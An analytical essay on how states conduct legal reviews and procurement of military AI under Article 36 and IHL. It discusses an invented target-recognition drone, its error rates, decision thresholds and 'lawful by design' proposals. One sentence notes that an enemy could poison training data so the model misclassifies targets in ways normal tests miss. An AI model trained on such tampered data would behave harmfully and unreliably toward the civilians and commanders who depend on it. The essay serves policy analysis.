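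Goussac and Liivoja don't say that the duties under Common Article 1 and Additional Protocol I are identical. They also want reviewers to consider human rights law and the law on the use of force where relevant, which Common Article 1 doesn't seem to require. Relying on Common Article 1 avoids the dispute over custom, but a state outside the Protocol might then be free to skip the early review, when a design is easiest to change, though it would still have to check its AI against IHL. A government that calls its reviews "policy" may also reject the view that Common Article 1 requires them.

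### What a review can show other states

Goussac and Liivoja also value reviews as a confidence-building measure. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. When states were drafting Additional Protocol I, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but few supported it, and the drafting states settled on national reviews. Goussac and Liivoja therefore see these reviews as the main way for a state to show that it can use its military AI lawfully.

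They don't expect states to publish the results, which may contain secrets. A state could instead explain how and when it conducts reviews and what standards it applies. That would be useful, but "demonstrate" seems too strong a word for it, because a published procedure shows only that a state has a way to find problems. A rival would still have to trust that the reviewers were rigorous and that anyone listened to them. Buchan notes that secrecy already makes people doubt whether some states carry out reviews at all.

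### An invented case: from the desert to a town

Goussac and Liivoja think four features of military AI make legal reviews less effective: it has many uses, it is constantly being developed, its reliability is doubtful, and it depends on industry. An invented case shows how these features could affect a reviewer.

Suppose an army buys a drone that finds and attacks tanks. In desert tests, its target-recognition model classified 95 per cent of vehicles correctly. The supplier retrains the model every month, and after six months the army wants to use the drone in a town.

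The 95 per cent figure doesn't tell the reviewer which mistakes the model makes. If it mostly misses tanks, the army loses some targets, but if it mostly mistakes lorries for tanks, it may kill civilians. Say it gets 5 per cent of each wrong. The results would then depend heavily on what else is on the road:

| Place | Tanks present | Civilian vehicles present | Tanks identified as tanks | Civilian vehicles identified as tanks |
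|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Town | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 50 |

On average, about 1 per cent of the vehicles the model classified as tanks in the desert would be civilian. In the town, 84 per cent would be, even if the model were just as accurate there. It would probably be less accurate, because AI systems tend to get worse when conditions differ from those in their training data.

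Based on the desert tests, the reviewer could reasonably approve the tested version of the drone for use in open desert with few civilians, perhaps on condition that a person confirms each target. He could not approve it for the town, but he also could not conclude that every use in a town would be unlawful, since the army might, for example, find a district that civilians have left. To assess its use in the town, he would need tests among buildings and traffic, and a description of how the army planned to use it there.

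The retraining is a separate problem, because the model in use is no longer the one he reviewed. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system new enough to need another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Altering defensive software so that it could attack an enemy's network would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose a similar test in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). They borrow it from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, which distinguishes significant changes from minor ones that don't affect what a tool does in operation.

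This works well for the lighter drone. It is less helpful for retraining, because the model's purpose stays the same but its mistakes may change, and nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the new version. A sensible compromise would be to test the model every month and send it back to the lawyers if it performed below an agreed level, especially on civilian vehicles. Moving the drone to the town would call for a new review even without retraining, because a review covers the expected use as well as the weapon.

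If an enemy had tampered with the training data, the model might misclassify certain targets in ways that normal tests would not reveal. The supplier might also refuse to share data the reviewer needed, though the legal duty would remain with the state. If the army used the model with the drone's cameras to watch a crowd in peacetime, the reviewer would have to consider human rights law too.

Someone would also have to set the agreed level for the monthly tests. IHL doesn't specify a number, so reviewers in two countries could both do their jobs properly even if one accepted errors on 5 per cent of civilian vehicles and the other only 1 per cent. They could also properly differ on whether a person must confirm every target, if their governments disagree about whether IHL requires human judgement.

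### Applying rules and making them

Goussac and Liivoja see this as the more fundamental limit, because a review applies existing law. Even if states improved their testing and got full access to suppliers' data, they would still have to decide together how much human involvement the law should require and which uses of AI to rule out.

Buchan expects a good deal from reviews within that limit. He describes them as a "dyadic process", in which reviewers identify the legal limits on a weapon and guide the commanders who use it. In his example, an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but is much less accurate at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they used the vehicle only in the right conditions. Goussac and Liivoja similarly think a robust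 review should set out the conditions for lawful use instead of simply permitting or prohibiting a system. A checklist could help the commander of the invented drone, but it couldn't settle how many errors are acceptable.

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders defended the usefulness of reviews in a 2023 article, *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Buchan cites it for the idea that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life, which he thinks goes further than Article 36 requires. If states can adapt reviews in this way, existing law might seem suitable for AWS already. Liivoja co-wrote both the article and the 2026 post, so he presumably sees no conflict between them. Adapted reviews might show that states can apply the current rules to AWS, but not that those rules are strict enough, a point disputed by governments that want a treaty.

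Goussac and Liivoja may distinguish a little too sharply between applying law and making it. If many states published similar conditions for using AWS and said the law required them, their reviews could gradually shape customary law. Sanders and Cavdarski hoped that the good practices might gain some "normative value" as more states helped to draft them. But reviews can shape the law in this way only if states are open about what their reviewers decide, and Goussac and Liivoja accept that states have good reasons to keep those decisions secret.

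Her position on new rules has also become less definite. In 2019 she wrote that IHL "inherently" requires human control over weapons, and assumed that agreed limits on autonomy were needed. In 2026 she and Liivoja treated the amount of human involvement as a question for states, and wrote of "whatever normative choices" states might make. The change may reflect her employer more than her opinions, because in 2019 she was writing as a lawyer for the ICRC, which later called for binding rules.

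Sanders and Cavdarski point out that even if a treaty banned some autonomous weapons, each government would still need a legal review to find out whether a new system fell under the ban.

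## What does she ask of states and companies when armed forces buy AI?

Goussac asks governments to decide what a military AI system must do, and what its supplier must prove, before they sign the contract. A legal reviewer who learns afterwards that the supplier won't share its test data has lost most of his bargaining power. In February 2026 Goussac and Boulanin applied this idea to the whole procurement process, in which armed forces work out what they need, choose a supplier, and test and accept what it delivers. In May she and Bruun warned that companies can help governments use AI lawfully but can't do that job for them.

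### Why governments want to buy faster

Armed forces designed their buying procedures for hardware, and the procedures are slow. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. AI companies work in weeks or months, as Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee.

Goussac and Boulanin attribute the hurry to buy AI to several pressures. The United States and China both treat AI as central to their military competition, and American allies have followed. The war in Ukraine has persuaded many armed forces that they need AI and must update it often, because an enemy can find countermeasures within months. Companies, which stand to gain from quicker purchases, have also lobbied for them.

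The old procedures also suit AI badly in other ways. They have fixed stages and are designed for requirements that stay the same, while developers keep retraining their models. They also rely on acceptance tests designed for hardware such as aircraft, which behave the same way under the same conditions. Governments have responded by working more closely with suppliers, fielding a basic version early and improving it later, and trying new ways to check that a system is lawful, safe and reliable.

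Ukraine has gone furthest towards letting soldiers buy their own equipment. Brave1, a state-led initiative founded in April 2023, runs an online marketplace where military units can directly buy any of more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but little is public about how the review works. The country's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose rules for AI in defence.

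In an earlier essay for SIPRI, Goussac warned that leaving purchases to individual units can reduce bureaucracy but also remove the officials who know enough about AI to recognize exaggerated sales claims. A rigorous central review of everything in the marketplace would largely solve this problem. Without one, Ukraine may have good reason to accept the risk while it is fighting for survival, but a ministry that copies its approach in peacetime does not have the same justification.

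Britain has kept more control at the centre. Its 2024 procurement model limits equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three, and by default the Ministry of Defence fields a "minimum deployable capability" and then improves it. A separate directive requires responsible practices in all defence AI projects. In November 2025 the ministry began piloting its AI Model Arena, which tests suppliers' models against military benchmarks. But Goussac and Boulanin point out that the procurement model does not explain how officials should apply the commitments on responsible AI when buying. They found a similar gap in the United States, where the Replicator initiative of August 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Public documents don't explain how the Pentagon's rules on testing and ethics fit into that timetable.

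### What a responsible buyer has to do

International law contains few rules on military purchases. Some treaties forbid their parties to acquire particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. Otherwise the main duty is the legal review under Article 36.

Non-binding policy commitments add more detail. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles for military AI, published between 2019 and 2025 by governments, NATO, the European Parliament and international summits. Most call for AI that is reliable, understandable and traceable, with someone accountable for it. Only the five most recent list lawfulness as a separate principle. The earlier documents may have taken it for granted, but a procurement official using one as a checklist would not find it listed.

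From the law and the principles together, they derive three requirements for buyers, and they argue that each of the ways to speed up purchases could help to meet one of them:

| How governments speed up | What a responsible buyer must do | How the faster method could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work closely with suppliers | Ask whether the armed forces need this AI at all | Discussions bring out what the system is for and whether something simpler would do | Suppliers start to shape the requirements |
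| Field early and improve later | Make clear who answers for each decision | Someone has to approve every new version | In the rush, nobody knows who approved what |
| Try new methods of assurance | Test suppliers' claims independently | Governments invest in testers and test facilities | Officials accept a supplier's assurance instead |

This is a useful way to think about reform, but none of the three countries offers public evidence that it has bought AI quickly and met all these requirements. Goussac and Boulanin also drew on interviews and a closed workshop, so readers can't check everything the officials told them. They urge states not to see responsible procurement as an additional burden, which seems optimistic because independent testing takes money, time and scarce experts. In an earlier essay, Goussac was more direct about the "tension" between streamlined and responsible buying.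 The better argument for testing early is that a government may otherwise spend more later on a system it can't lawfully use.

### Three recommendations, and a briefing in Geneva

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their procurement procedures to meet their legal obligations and policy commitments. The most important stages are writing the requirements and writing the contract. In the invented example of the tank-hunting drone whose supplier retrains its model every month, the army could have required the supplier to report errors on tanks and on civilian vehicles separately, hand over the documents a legal reviewer needs, and submit each retrained model for testing. The reviewer would then have a right to the information.

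They also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. A start-up could then design for these requirements from the beginning, which is cheaper than rebuilding a finished product. But they don't suggest any figures. A government that published an acceptable error rate for civilian vehicles would reveal much about how it interprets the law. This would help other states, but the government might fear also showing an enemy where its systems are weak. Some of the most useful expectations may therefore end up in confidential contracts.

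Finally, they ask states to discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, because each government is working out the same problems alone and without a shared vocabulary. They presented the report at a side event of the GGE in Geneva on 3 March 2026, with Major Paul Owens of Canada's Department of National Defence, who described his country's approach to responsible military AI. According to SIPRI, participants discussed the need for guidance on turning broad principles into buying practice and were interested in bringing procurement into international talks. SIPRI organised the event with the Canadian department, which had also helped fund the research, so we can't tell from this account how sceptical governments reacted.

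Others have since taken up the subject. Goussac and Boulanin had named the UN's informal exchanges on military AI, planned for Geneva in 2026, as an early opportunity. Irma Arguello spoke there in June, and her *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* proposes five questions for governments to ask before they sign a military AI contract. She worries in particular that states that import AI will become dependent on those who supply it. This complicates the recommendation on suppliers, because a small country can publish its expectations but may not buy enough for a large company to care about them. Companies would have more reason to meet expectations that several buyers set jointly. A 2026 conference on cyber conflict in Tallinn also led to a series of posts on the subject, which begins with the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through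 Defense Procurement* (2026).

### What can companies design into a system?

Many states now agree that armed forces should consider IHL during the design of an AI system, an idea known as "lawful by design". Bruun and Goussac accept this. Designers choose the training data, the test conditions and how much the system does on its own. They also set decision thresholds, the points at which software classifies something as a target.

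An engineer can decide a legal question without realising it when she sets a threshold. Suppose the drone's software scores every vehicle from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a tank. On a road with 10 tanks and 100 lorries, a threshold of 0.6 might pick out nine tanks and five lorries, while a threshold of 0.9 might pick out six tanks and one lorry. If the engineer chooses 0.6 because customers want a drone that misses few tanks, she has accepted a greater risk to lorry drivers to hit three more tanks.

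People mean different things by "lawful by design". Some want to translate legal rules into code, others want legal reviews and risk assessments during design, and others want to hold companies to standards. Bruun and Goussac worry that governments will trust companies to do too much before anyone has settled what companies should do.

Companies may not know enough about IHL, which is one reason for caution. Bruun and Goussac checked company websites and recruitment pages and found that references to IHL were largely absent, including at Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Shield AI, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Some firms, such as Thales, Northrop Grumman and Microsoft, present themselves as responsible or ethical but do not mention IHL compliance as part of this.

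Such a check shows what companies advertise to customers and recruits. If they competed on their knowledge of IHL or were hiring many specialists in it, the check would probably find some sign of this. But a company may already employ such lawyers, hire outside ones, or deal with the law in confidential contracts. Bruun and Goussac also don't list their search terms or say when they looked. A search for "IHL" alone could miss relevant material, because many military lawyers call it "the law of armed conflict". In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) cite a statement in which Palantir accepts a responsibility to ensure that its customers' obligations under that law have "informed" its products. They add that this is not necessarily a promise to ensure compliance. The check therefore suggests that IHL is not much of a selling point, but it doesn't show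 that these companies lack expertise in it.

Bruun and Goussac also argue that nobody can engineer compliance into a product, because compliance depends on how and where people use the product. The engineer who chose the threshold of 0.6 doesn't know whether the army will send the drone to the desert or the town. Even a system with built-in red lines can contribute to a violation if soldiers don't understand its limits or use it in conditions its designers did not expect.

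They also caution that IHL applies primarily to states. A government can't excuse an unlawful attack by pointing to a supplier's assurances, so it must be able to check those assurances through its own experts or trusted outsiders.

### Those who expect more of design

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, has more confidence in design. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commissioners ask states and companies to build ethical and legal compliance into AI from the earliest stage. They recommend techniques such as "enveloping", which prevents a system from acting outside limits people set in advance, and "hard choice flagging", which refers morally difficult decisions to a person. They also want companies to include legal experts in their teams and create safeguards to stop anyone repurposing their systems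 for unlawful uses.

Bruun and Goussac have a good answer to the more ambitious of these hopes. An envelope could keep the drone inside an agreed area, but it would not protect a lorry there that the software misidentified as a tank. Software can flag a hard choice only if it detects one. Many small companies also can't afford an IHL lawyer.

But the commissioners apply their approach to training, testing and military institutions as well as design, and they insist that people cannot delegate legal obligations in armed conflict to machines. They also think legal reviews alone may be insufficient now that industry does so much of the development, and they encourage states to use contracts to make suppliers show early that they have reduced the risks. Goussac and Boulanin recommend much the same. Goussac commented on the Commission's work before publication, and Boulanin was one of its expert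 advisers. Goussac's article with Bruun is best read as a warning about how governments might use the slogan, since the Commission's own proposals already include most of the qualifications.

Sari and Evans present a harder challenge. They agree that most companies lack the necessary expertise and that only the state can decide what its obligations require. But they still want systems designed from the start to be compatible with the law, because many companies now develop products with private money before they have a government customer. Article 36 does not apply while a company works independently. By the time a ministry reviews the product, it may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a weapon it can't use lawfully. The more it needs the weapon, the more tempted it will be to interpret the law loosely.

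Sari and Evans illustrate what good design would mean with a fictional system from a British government teaching exercise. The system recommends an urgent strike based on flawed information about where civilians are, without giving the commander a clear rationale or any warning of its uncertainty. The strike causes excessive civilian harm. The commander could have had her staff check everything by hand, but that would have removed most of the advantage of using AI. Sari and Evans conclude that designers must give users the information they need to satisfy themselves that they are acting lawfully. This avoids much of the objection that nobody can engineer compliance, because it leaves compliance to the commander and requires designers only to make it possible.

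Bruun and Goussac's article does not really solve the problem of late reviews, because independent testing can reveal a bad design only after the company has built it. The recommendation to publish expectations does address the problem. Sari and Evans cite Goussac and Boulanin in making a similar proposal, but go further by asking Britain's defence ministry to advise companies directly and, where necessary, to "mandate" design with compliance in mind. Goussac and her co-authors rely mainly on guidance and contracts, which affect only companies that want to sell to the government concerned. This may be enough for a weapon with few other buyers, if the government is prepared to refuse to buy it.

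The phrase "states, not industry" also slightly oversimplifies how the law divides responsibility. Sari and Evans note that in Britain a company's employees could face prosecution for aiding certain war crimes, and that the government can refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that a buyer will use the product for serious violations. Britain also accepts a duty to ensure that everyone within its jurisdiction respects the Geneva Conventions. But these rules mostly concern how people use a weapon, and hardly any require a company to design a lawful one. Bruun and Goussac are therefore right to put the main burden on governments.

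Britain does not yet do enough to help companies follow the law. Sari and Evans counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant section of the Ministry of Defence's AI directive, and three on law. One of the three tells companies to get their own legal advice on the rules that apply to their product. The ministry's weapons-review lawyers know the rules its forces must follow, but they have no mandate to advise start-ups, which need the help most.
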